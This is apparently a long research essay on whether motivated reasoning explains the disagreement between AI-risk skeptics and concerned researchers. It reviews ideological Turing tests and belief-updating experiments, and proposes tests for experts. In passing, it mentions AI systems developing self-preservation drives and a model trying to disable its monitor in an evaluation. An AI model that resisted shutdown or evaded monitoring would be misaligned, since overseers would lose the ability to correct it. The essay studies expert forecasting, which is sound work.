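The averages are easier to interpret than the pass rates. A pass rate of 54% could be good or bad, because many genuine arguments also get ratings below their own average, and Brand and colleagues don't say which it is. Meat eaters gave genuine arguments for eating meat such middling ratings that a vegan's imitation could pass with a 4, "neither agree nor disagree." When only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as a pass, the vegans' pass rate fell to 32%, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%. Without the genuine arguments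 for comparison, vegans would have looked much worse at understanding their opponents.

Writing something the other side would agree with is also easier than writing something that could pass as theirs. Nearly every concerned AI researcher would agree that companies have incentives to cut corners on safety, but someone could write that without understanding why these researchers expect catastrophe.

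Brand and colleagues propose the test as a measure of open-mindedness because people who passed thought better of their opponents, but the differences were mostly small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 58% of those who passed and 56% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral under the usual standard for passing, but the figures were 70% and 44% under the stricter one. People who spent more time reading about the subject or discussing it with opponents were no more likely to pass, and on vaccines, those who reported more discussion did slightly worse.

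Before rating began, the researchers put every argument into the first person and removed insults. They changed one writer's description of vaccine refusers as idiots who expect to become magnetic to "I think I will become magnetic." These edits kept raters from recognizing the writer's side, but anyone looking for motivated reasoning would want to keep a record of the insults.

### The argument lists from the 2023 collaboration

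Nobody appears to have run a blinded test of this kind on AI risk. The closest thing is a survey at the end of the 2023 collaboration, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps for the three best arguments that each side had put forward. They grouped the answers into themes, which largely matched:

| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
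| Extinction requires many things to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Yes | Yes |
| There is little reason to think AI will want to harm people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For higher risk** | | |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new | Yes | Yes |
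| AI is progressing fast | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals will seek similar means, such as resources | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Yes | Yes |
| Developers have incentives to be careless | Yes | Yes |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Yes | No |
| Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky | No | Yes |
| Even an unlikely danger this large calls for caution | Rarely | Yes |

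The omission of timing matters more than the others because the camps' long-range forecasts differed mainly in when they expected severe harm. The concerned camp could list most of the skeptics' arguments and still leave out one that accounts for much of the gap between the camps. The skeptics added an argument for caution that the concerned camp seldom made. It gives a reason to act even if catastrophe is unlikely, so someone who puts the probability at 25% has little need for it.

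The survey lacked most of the safeguards of an ideological Turing test. The researchers compared the lists themselves, knowing which camp had written each answer. No judges from either camp read an unlabeled mix of genuine and imitated arguments, and nobody had decided in advance how close a match would count as a pass. Combining a camp's answers into one list can also hide poor summaries by individual members. Participants named the arguments they considered best, which may not be the ones their opponents find most convincing.

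The individual answers suggest that blinded judges would have been useful. Blake, a skeptic, imitated the concerned camp's irritation as well as its reasoning and accused the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness." Eve, another skeptic, wrote that instrumental convergence, the idea about similar means in the table, was "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions," which sounds like a skeptic making a concession. Flint wrote that AI would attain "super-sentience," but the usual arguments for concern are about AI systems' capabilities and goals and don't require consciousness. Flint may have misunderstood those arguments or just used an odd word for superintelligence.

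Some participants still felt misunderstood. Six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the skeptics as a group, and three said they were dissatisfied. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. In their comments, some participants said the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize, and that it may take longer to reach.

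In the survey, Wesley, a concerned participant, correctly listed the difficulty of killing literally everyone and the historical evidence against explosive growth among the skeptics' arguments. Yet Wesley could not understand Blake's forecast of one in a thousand. Wesley may not have fully understood the skeptics' position, since someone who did should be able to reconstruct that number from their premises, even while rejecting them.

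### Where ignorance is still a likely explanation

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The idea is central to the usual case for concern about AI catastrophe, so many of these experts would probably have failed a test that asked them to explain that case.

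The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Among those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

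The evidence for that is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Skepticism can also cause ignorance, since people seldom study a theory they find implausible. 51% of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which means many accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

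Field also gave each expert a short passage to read, usually one warning about powerful technology, and their views hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, an introduction to the arguments should have had some effect. But 87 people finished that part of the survey, and they were divided among four passages, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

Like the skeptics, the most concerned experts had gaps in their knowledge. They were slightly less familiar with the technical concepts of ordinary machine learning, and a test that asked them to argue as a skeptical engineer might have exposed this.

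### Why a good advocate can pass

Caplan called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom." But lawyers routinely learn the other side's case in order to defeat it, and a motivated expert can do the same. Suppose that an expert who refuses to change their mind is equally likely to be ignorant of the other side's case, to know it and resist it because of a directional motive, or to know it and resist it on principle. Suppose also that 20% of people who don't know the case can pass, compared with 70% of those who do:

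| Explanation for the refusal | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 33% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Motivated reasoning | 33% | 44% | 21% |
| Principled resistance | 33% | 44% | 21% |

The test provides good evidence about ignorance, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations unless motivated people pass more or less often than others. They might pass less often because they avoid opposing arguments, or more often because they study them for weaknesses, as Taber and Lodge's students did when they spent extra time on arguments they disliked. In the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, strong partisans imitated the other party as convincingly as weak ones did. If strong partisans have stronger directional motives, this supports assuming that motivated people pass as often as others, although a test that nearly everyone passes wouldn't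 reveal much of a difference anyway.

Someone may also fail the test by giving a caricature, either because they know no better or because they dislike the other side and enjoy making it look foolish. To tell these apart, organizers could first ask a skeptic to describe the case for AI catastrophe, then offer a bonus for a version accepted by judges who are worried about AI catastrophe. If the skeptic gives a good account only when offered the bonus, they knew the argument all along. This would be evidence of hostility, but not that hostility had affected the skeptic's forecast.

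Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it. In the 2023 collaboration, this would count against both camps, since each could state much of the other's case and neither accepted it. Libresco passed as a Christian in 2011 while still an atheist, and became a Catholic about a year later. Her conversion may not support Caplan's argument, because an atheist who was already drawn to Christianity would probably have been good at imitating it.

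### Vocabulary, writing skill and language models

Judges often rely on cues that have little to do with understanding. Caplan wrote in another Econlib post (2011) that when he voted in Libresco's test, he took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake. One Catholic did well posing as an atheist partly because the judges thought no Christian would like a certain webcomic. A liberal Christian's honest answers did badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism.

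An AI skeptic could exploit such cues by mentioning a few well-known posts and using "instrumental convergence" correctly once. A superforecaster who understood the idea but called it something else might fail. Skeptics may also be easier to imitate than concerned researchers, who share a vocabulary and a body of writing. Skeptics may have little in common except a low forecast, so judges would have fewer grounds for calling an imitation of one wrong. This is another reason to compare imitators with genuine members of the camp they are imitating.

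Language models make written tests much less useful, because a participant can now submit a model's statement of the other side's case, and judges may not notice. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judging whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Language models are not necessarily good judges either. In 2024, GPT-4 was even more likely than human readers to accept people posing as Democrats and Republicans as genuine.

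The supervised conversation that Caplan first proposed would avoid much of this. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing, but to reduce hostility rather than to measure understanding. For AI risk, judges could ask the impostor a question that the standard arguments don't settle. A skeptic posing as a concerned researcher might have to say how a finding of dangerous capabilities would change their forecast, and then defend the answer. The concerned participants in 2023 disagreed about whether such a finding would be alarming or reassuring, so either answer could be convincing. The judges would have to decide whether a concerned researcher might give the same reasons for it.

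## Experiments in which the correct update is known

Nobody can say how far a paper on AI takeover should move a skeptic's forecast. Economists avoid this problem by replacing the paper with a signal whose reliability they set. They might tell participants that a computer will report whether a statement is true, and that two in three of its reports are correct. A report of "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and Bayes' rule gives the exact belief each participant should hold afterward. People who update too much after welcome reports and too little after unwelcome ones can't explain the difference by saying that the unwelcome evidence was weaker.

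### Separating under-reaction from asymmetry

Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, ran an experiment of this kind with 326 students at New York University. Each student estimated the probability of four events, such as having done well on a quiz. For each event, the student then saw three reports, each with a two-thirds chance of being right, and gave a new probability after each one.

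Coutts paid the students in a way that rewards honesty. After a student states a probability, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than the stated probability, the student gets a prize with a percentage chance equal to the number. Otherwise, the student gets the prize if the event is true. If a student believes the probability is 60% but says 80%, and the computer draws 70, the student is left with what they believe is a 60% chance of the prize instead of a 70% chance.

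To analyze the answers, Coutts followed a regression from Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*. In simplified form it is:

log odds after = δ × log odds before + β_good × λ (if the news is good) − β_bad × λ (if the news is bad) + error

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio, which is log 2 for a report with a two-thirds chance of being right. The researcher uses the answers to estimate δ, the weight people give to their earlier belief, and the two βs, the weights they give to good and bad news. All three weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If both βs are below 1, people under-react to news in general, which economists call conservatism. Asymmetry is a difference between the two βs.

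The table follows three people who start at 50% and give their earlier beliefs full weight:

| Person | β_good | β_bad | After one good report | After one bad report | After ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| Asymmetric | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 43% | 80% |

After a single report, the asymmetric person's belief is within two percentage points of the conservative person's, so an experimenter needs many participants to distinguish the two patterns. But the difference accumulates, and after twenty reports that should cancel out, the asymmetric person's belief has risen from 50% to 80%.

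The regression takes each person's first answer as given. If a motive had already lowered a skeptic's prior by a fixed factor, as in Little's model, all three numbers would still equal 1.

### Good and bad news about oneself

In two well-known experiments, people responded differently to good and bad news when they cared about the answer. In one, *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people information about their own intelligence and beauty. After good news, people's beliefs were fairly close to what Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they paid little attention to how strong the information was, updated far less predictably, and were averse to learning more. On a neutral subject, the direction of the news made no difference.

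Möbius and colleagues asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test. People gave substantially more weight to positive reports about their performance than to negative ones, and too little weight to reports overall. When some participants later did the same task on behalf of a robot, both biases were much weaker.

Later experiments often did not find the asymmetry. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2022) lists three experiments in which people updated more from good news and five in which they did not. In one of the five, Barron's *Belief updating*, people stood to gain an extra £10 if a ball had come from a particular urn, but they did not give extra weight to signs that it had. Another, by Thomas Buser and colleagues, found that people updated too little about their performance on several tasks, but found no overall asymmetry. A third, by Seda Ertac,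 found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance than to good news.

Coutts also found that students gave more weight to bad news, but they also gave more weight to reports of "no" about neutral events such as the roll of a die. They deviated from Bayes' rule in the same ways on these neutral events, where they had no pride to protect. Without that result, a researcher might have used pride to explain why students updated substantially differently about their own quiz scores than about another student's score.

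This matters for any test with forecasters of AI risk, because "no" is nearly always the reassuring answer to a question about catastrophe. If forecasters respond more strongly to "no" than to "yes" on every subject, skeptics will seem to favor welcome news and concerned experts will seem to favor unwelcome news, even if neither camp has a motive. The organizers would first have to measure both camps' responses to dice.

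Coutts also found that the under-reaction came entirely from occasions when students left their answer unchanged. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration often said that an event would not change their forecast, but people with no stake in the answer also often leave theirs unchanged, even when they know exactly how reliable the evidence is and can earn money by using it.

The results of these experiments may differ partly because some participants expected to find out the truth and others did not. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) cites an experiment by Drobner in which asymmetric updating was stronger among participants who did not expect to learn the answer at the end. Few people who forecast the probability of extinction by 2100 expect to learn the answer either.

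Bolte and Fan's own experiment concerns a mistake that is easy to make with a large literature, which is to count copied evidence as independent. They gave people two reports on whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. Each report was right two-thirds of the time, but there was a 50% chance that the second was a copy of the first. Two matching reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 if they are independent and 2 if one is a copy. Someone who doesn't know which should use 2.5. People who saw two favorable reports put the chance that the reports were independent about 4 percentage points higher than people who saw two unfavorable ones. This difference disappeared when the reports were about a ball drawn at random.

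The effect was too small to make people's beliefs about their scores significantly asymmetric. But a researcher worried about AI catastrophe could make the same mistake by counting three papers about one experiment as three separate warnings, and a skeptic could make it by counting several essays that repeat one historical comparison as separate reassurances.

### Partisans who think carefully

AI experts are probably better at reasoning than most people, but that might only make them better at defending what they want to believe. Kahan's experiment seemed to support this idea, because the most reflective participants gave the most partisan grades to a test of reflection. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that how people grade evidence is different from what they believe after seeing it. They cite a study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee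 were especially critical of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs. In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half favored Democrats and half favored Republicans, and half of each kind were true. After each rating, participants saw a report of "true" or "false" that was right two-thirds of the time. Later they rated all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw "true" should have gone to 75%, so a second rating of 80% would be 5 points too high. Participants also took a seven-question test of analytic thinking in which the obvious answers were wrong.

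People who did better on the thinking test tended to end up closer to the correct beliefs. The correlation between their test scores and their average error in percentage points was −0.20 (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation), and it was −0.18 in a second study with 1,004 people. The correlations were weaker, at −0.06 and −0.07, when the researchers measured error by the ratio of the reported belief to the correct one.

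In the first study, low scorers moved too little after reports that favored their party and too far after reports that didn't. High scorers moved more than low scorers after favorable reports and less after unfavorable ones, which brought them closer to the correct belief in both cases. Without knowing the correct update, a researcher would probably have concluded that careful thinkers are more biased.

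The second study is less convincing on this point because participants had to judge for themselves how reliable the reports were, and Tappin and colleagues calculated each correct belief from the judgment a person gave just after seeing the report. If someone rated the reports as more reliable after a welcome one and less reliable after an unwelcome one, beliefs that followed from those ratings would count as unbiased. The first study avoids this problem because it used the true reliability for everyone.

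Tappin and colleagues found little political bias at any level of analytic thinking. They suggest this may be because their statements were about matters such as wages and unemployment rather than deeply entrenched disputes such as gun control. The dispute over AI catastrophe is probably somewhere between these in how entrenched it is, since most of the public has no settled position on it but some experts have built careers on theirs.

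### A measure that opponents agreed on

Researchers who disagree about who is biased also tend to disagree about how to measure bias. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates. They listed 44 ways that earlier researchers had measured rigidity and found only one that they all accepted, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

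The researchers then tested 52 political statements and 46 sources of information on about 2,000 people to find material that favored neither side. In one pair of statements, the first said that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second said that state economies do better under Republican governors. The 6,181 participants in the two main studies rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read that research at a particular university supported it, and rated its accuracy again.

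Most people moved toward the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives moved 12.8. These differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. Extremism had a similarly small effect. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more extreme than average moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

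Even these small effects may not reflect bias, because the study measured movement in points and had no correct update to compare it with. Extremists probably start more often near the ends of the scale, where the same evidence moves an unbiased person fewer points.

The collaborators deliberately did not decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. They all accepted the numbers, but they acknowledged that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are the same could both take the results as support. If the two AI camps designed a test together, they could avoid this by writing down beforehand how large a bias would have to be to matter.

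### A source that always tells the truth or always lies

Thaler argues that the effects of motives are hard to detect in experiments with informative signals because people's ordinary errors, especially under-reaction, are much larger. Thaler's solution is to use a message that gives an honest person no information about its source.

One question told participants that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants first gave a median estimate, meaning a number that they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message that the answer was above their estimate, or that it was below. The message came from one of two sources, True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants weren't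 told which, and had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News. (The correct answer to the question was 53.)

Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that the source is truthful, and the message says "above." A truthful source sends this message if the answer is above the estimate, and a lying source sends it if the answer is below. By Bayes' rule:

P(truthful, given "above") = p × P(answer above) / [p × P(answer above) + (1 − p) × P(answer below)]

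Because the estimate is the person's own median, P(answer above) and P(answer below) are both 1/2 and cancel, leaving p. The same calculation for "below" also gives p, so an honest person trusts both messages equally. Someone who under-reacts to all evidence will also trust them equally, because neither message gives any evidence about whether to trust it.

Thaler's design depends on using each person's median. If the organizers instead told everyone that the answer was above 50, someone already 90% sure that it was would have good reason to trust the source, and someone 90% sure that it wasn't would have good reason to distrust it. Kahan's design has this problem, which Thaler avoids by fitting the message to each person's prior.

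Thaler models a motivated person as someone who acts on an extra, imaginary signal:

log odds that the source is truthful = log odds of p + φ × (m_truthful − m_lying)

Here m is how attractive the person finds each possibility, given the message, and φ is how susceptible they are to motivated reasoning. If φ is zero, they follow Bayes' rule. A Republican who would like to believe that crime rose under Obama wants the message "above" to be true, and so trusts it more.

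### What Thaler found

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who finished it, 987 passed attention and comprehension checks. Of these, 627 preferred the Democratic Party, 270 preferred the Republican Party, and 90 rated the two equally and did not count toward most results. The nine political topics were crime under Obama, upward mobility, racial discrimination in hiring, girls' and boys' math grades, refugees and crime, scientists' views on climate change, gun laws, the politics of journalists, and which party's supporters had done better on the questions. Participants also estimated how their own scores compared with other people's.

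On the political topics, people thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true if it favored their party. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect was significant for eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. People also trusted messages telling them they had done better than others. People trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more, and unwelcome ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and confirmed the results.

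People also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on political topics, but did not trust them more on neutral questions. True messages always pointed from a person's estimate toward the correct answer, and false ones pointed away from it. If someone's estimate was already too high because they wanted the answer to be high, a message that the answer was even higher would be false but welcome to them.

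Average trust of 57% across all the political messages implies about 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. The odds for the two differ by a factor of about 1.45. The median forecasts in the 2023 collaboration ended up a factor of 208 apart, so it would take more than 14 distortions of this size, multiplied together, to create a gap that large. A motive this weak could not produce that gap through one argument, but it might over years of reading.

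One objection is that people may not report their true medians. Someone who thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is higher than their stated estimate will give a message saying "above" a 54.5% chance of being true and one saying "below" a 45.5% chance. That is a gap of 9 points with no motivated reasoning. Thaler accepts that Bayesians could produce the results if they stated estimates that leaned away from their party's side, perhaps because they hadn't thought hard enough at first, but considers this explanation unlikely. One reason is that people spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones, so they didn't seem to be reconsidering only when the news was good.

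Good news alone also doesn't seem to be enough to cause motivated reasoning. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), Thaler tested over 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where everyone would prefer the same answer but nobody's ego or politics is involved. People did not trust good news more than bad, and the estimate was precise. This makes comfort a less likely source of bias about AI than reputation or loyalty to a camp. But a comforting answer about AI concerns the experts' own survival, and they might want to believe it more than they want to believe that infant mortality is low elsewhere.

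### A version for AI experts

Thaler suggests that researchers can use the design for any factual question with a numerical answer. For AI experts, the organizers would need answers that they already have but that participants can't look up or remember. They could ask how many incidents a database of AI accidents recorded last month, before its publication, or in what percentage of runs a model tried to disable its monitor in an unreleased evaluation. A test with the two camps might go as follows:

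1. Each participant gives a median estimate for about 30 questions, including some on subjects where neither camp has a stake.
2. For each question, the participant says whether a higher or lower answer would better support their overall view of AI risk.
3. The organizers explain the two sources. For each question, a computer chooses one at random and says whether the answer is above or below the participant's estimate.
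4. The participant gives the probability that the source is truthful, and earns more the more accurate these probabilities are.
5. The organizers reveal the answers and sources.

A concerned expert who estimates 40 incidents would probably welcome the message "above 40", and a skeptic who estimates 15 would probably welcome "below 15". Each should trust an "above" message and a "below" message equally. The skeptic cannot explain a difference in trust by calling the database alarmist, because the estimate of 15 should already account for any suspicion that the database inflates its counts.

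The second step is necessary because it isn't always obvious what an expert wants to be true. A concerned researcher may dread a high score on a difficult benchmark even though it supports their belief that AI is advancing quickly. An engineer at an AI company who is skeptical about catastrophe may still hope for a high score. If the organizers guessed these motives wrongly, real biases in opposite directions could cancel out. Incident counts and rates of misbehavior would be easier to interpret than benchmark scores.

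Forecasters should be better than Thaler's participants at giving a true median, but they would also be better at gaming the payments. Under Thaler's rules, someone who thinks every answer from 0 to 20 is equally likely expects to score 170 points with an honest estimate of 10. Giving 20 instead lowers the expected score for the estimate by 5 points, but it makes it obvious which source is lying, which raises the expected total to 190. The organizers can prevent this by collecting every estimate before they mention the messages, as in the steps above. It would be harder to stop a concerned expert from lowering an estimate to seem reasonable, which could produce a false sign of bias.

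The test could detect bias in a group of experts but not in a single expert. If AI experts' answers varied about as much as those of Thaler's participants, 22 experts answering 30 questions each would give a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a 9-point gap. For a single expert, the standard error would be about 10 points, which is larger than the gap.

### Why the question can't be about catastrophe

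The organizers can't run this test on AI catastrophe itself because they would need to know the answer to write the True News messages. Nobody will know until 2100 whether a catastrophe has happened by then. The organizers also can't tell an expert whether the true probability is above or below the expert's estimate, because there is no agreed figure to compare it with.

The method would fail even if someone knew the future, because catastrophe is a yes-or-no question and has no useful median. If a source that was equally likely to tell the truth or lie announced that a catastrophe would happen, each expert should assign the same probability to the source being truthful as they had assigned to catastrophe. The two camps would therefore disagree about the source even without motivated reasoning.

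The closest usable question may be about other people's forecasts. The organizers could survey a new group of AI researchers about the probability of extinction and, before publishing the results, ask participants to estimate the median answer. Both camps would probably like to learn that other researchers agree with them, and the organizers would know the correct answer.

A bias on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. In the experiments by Buser and colleagues, a person's tendency to under-react to news was stable across tasks, but their tendency to favor good news was not. An expert may therefore favor welcome messages about incident counts but judge arguments for extinction fairly, or the reverse. A bias about incident counts would also barely change the forecast of an expert who thinks the counts have little to do with extinction.

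A finding of no bias would be just as hard to generalize. Participants would know they were about to see the answers, and Drobner's result suggests that people engage in less wishful thinking when they expect to learn the truth. They would also be judging one-line messages, whereas an argument about AI takeover has many steps, and someone who dislikes its conclusion can look for a reason to doubt each one.

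## Experiments on arguing a side before seeing the evidence

When an experiment uses signals of known reliability, researchers can calculate how much people should change their beliefs. But experts learn about AI from papers, essays and speeches, and nobody knows how strong that evidence is. To test people with such material, researchers need a feature of honest reasoning that doesn't depend on the strength of the arguments. Little and Nunnari use the order of the evidence, because an honest person who learns the same facts in a different order should end up with the same belief.

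### Why the order should not matter

Each piece of evidence adds a number to the log odds, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the total. This is true even when one fact changes the meaning of another. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance that an AI model hides its abilities, and an even chance that a test for this works perfectly rather than giving random results. The test comes back positive, and the expert's probability that the model hides its abilities rises to 75%. If the expert then learns that the test works, the probability rises to 100%, and if the expert learns that it is random, the probability falls back to 50%. An expert who learns about the test's quality first stays at 50% until seeing the result, but also ends at 100% or 50%.

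A motive that appears partway through can break this rule. Suppose people start at 50% on some policy and read two reasons for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and two against, each with a ratio of 1/3. Those who already know they must argue for the policy might take in 90% of the reasons for it and 50% of the reasons against. On average, they take in 0.8 more reasons for the policy than against it, enough to move them to 71%. Those who know they must argue against it end at 29% in the same way. Those who learn their side only after reading can't filter the reasons to suit it, so they stay at 50% on average.

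If the two sides disagree more when people learn their side before reading the reasons than when they learn it afterward, that is evidence that their side shaped how they read them. Researchers can test this without knowing how strong the reasons were. But the test assumes that people don't reinterpret what they read once they learn their side. Someone who did this for every reason could be badly biased without showing an order effect.

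### Learning which party supports a measure

In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans online and asked how likely they would be to vote for each of six real ballot measures. One would have introduced ranked-choice voting in Colorado, and another would have abolished the office of treasurer in Galveston County, Texas. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short reason for or against the measure. Half the time they saw the politicians' positions first, and half the time they saw the reason first.

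Much of what people did looked like motivated reasoning, but an honest person who trusts their own party's judgment would do the same things. People rated reasons that agreed with their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also thought better of reasons they knew matched their party's position. An endorsement from their own party, with the other party opposed, raised their support by about 12 percentage points compared with the reverse, while a favorable reason raised it by 5 or 6 points compared with an unfavorable one.

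Whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reasons made no detectable difference. If party loyalty had affected how people took in the reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when they saw it first, but it mattered slightly less. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an extra effect of much more than one point. People were also no better at remembering reasons that suited their party when they had seen the endorsement first, though the memory estimates were less precise.

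### Having to argue for it

The second experiment, with about 1,500 more people and three of the measures, gave no information about parties. Everyone knew they would have to write an argument, and the researchers randomly chose whether they would argue for or against the measure. Half the time, participants learned their side before reading four short pieces of information, and half the time they learned it afterward. They then wrote their arguments, with a bonus for the more persuasive of two writers, and said again how likely they would be to vote for the measure.

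This time the order mattered. The table gives the difference in voting intention, in percentage points, between people whose own party endorsed the measure and people whose party opposed it, or between people who argued for it and people who argued against it:

| | Party endorsement | Side to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Learned after the other information | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Learned before the other information | 11.7 | 11.8 |
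| Effect of learning it first | −0.8 | 4.7 |
| Standard error of that effect | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A randomly chosen side is no evidence of whether a measure is good. But learning that side at the outset and then arguing for it shifted people slightly more than replacing four unfavorable pieces of information with four favorable ones, which shifted them by about 10 points.

Late learners didn't have a side while they read, so their 7-point gap isn't evidence of biased reading. They may have persuaded themselves as they wrote, wanted to appear consistent, or taken the assignment as a hint that their side was the better one. Early learners had the same reasons to shift, so only their additional 4.7 points could reflect biased reading.

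Little and Nunnari had preregistered both order comparisons, publicly committing to them before collecting the data. They had also preregistered a prediction about memory. If people pay more attention to information that helps their side, those who know their side in advance should remember more of it. Their share of correct answers was 1.7 percentage points higher, but the standard error was 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

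Two analyses that the researchers devised afterward fit the idea of selective attention better. Between the first and fourth pieces of information, people who knew they would argue for a measure moved about 2 points toward it relative to people who knew they would argue against it, which is roughly half of the order effect. People also used helpful information in their arguments slightly more often if they had known their side when they read it. The researchers used a language model to identify which information each argument used, and its results correlated only moderately with human readers' judgments.

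### Other reasons the order might matter

People remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, even when they have no motive to. Little and Nunnari limited this problem by always putting the endorsement or the assigned side first or last. If ordinary memory had caused the order effect in the second experiment, it probably would have caused one in the first too.

An explanation based on how context aids memory is harder to rule out. In an older experiment, people remembered vague sentences about sorting things into groups much better if they knew beforehand that the subject was laundry. Knowing one's side may similarly help the reader organize the information.

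Early learners also had two separate occasions to move toward their side, when they learned it and when they wrote the argument, while late learners had both at once. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that separating the two steps may have produced a larger total shift. The reading period explains half of the effect, and this separation could account for some of the other half.

People can attend to evidence selectively even when they have no wish to believe a particular conclusion. These participants wanted a bonus for persuading others, and it is sensible for someone writing a case for a measure to look for material that supports it. They later made the mistake of judging the measure as if they had read both sides equally carefully. This makes their beliefs less accurate, but it is a milder failing than not wanting to know the truth.

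The two experiments are also harder to compare than they seem. Participants in the first read one reason per measure, while those in the second read four pieces of information and so had more to filter. Few participants probably cared much about the Galveston County treasurer, either. A version with party endorsements and four reasons would show whether the difference came from arguing or from the amount of reading.

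### Litigants and debaters

Little and Nunnari took the idea of varying when people learn their side partly from a bargaining experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. The economist David Autor describes its design in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Paired participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They guessed what the judge had awarded, for a small payment if they were accurate, and then tried to agree on a settlement before legal fees used up their money. Some learned which side they represented before reading the testimony, and others only after guessing.

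*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares such experiments and reports that learning their roles before seeing the evidence widened the gap between partners' guesses of the judge's award by about $25,000. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large.

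The guesses don't truly test the effect of order, because the late learners guessed before they had a side. The negotiations come closer, since by then everyone knew their role and had read the same pages. Pairs who had learned their roles before reading more often failed to settle.

In a follow-up with 49 pairs of business students, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In these pairs, the average gap between the two students' guesses was about $4,700 and 4% failed to settle, compared with $21,800 and 35% in the other pairs. The instructions also warned that judges' rulings are often worse than each side expects, which may have shown students which way to adjust their guesses. But in earlier work, just telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents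 to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Experienced advocates are harder to study because they usually choose their side. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favor their clients, but as Spamann (2024) notes in a short review, this could be because of how lawyers choose whom to represent. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organizers assign sides at random and debaters know that they do.

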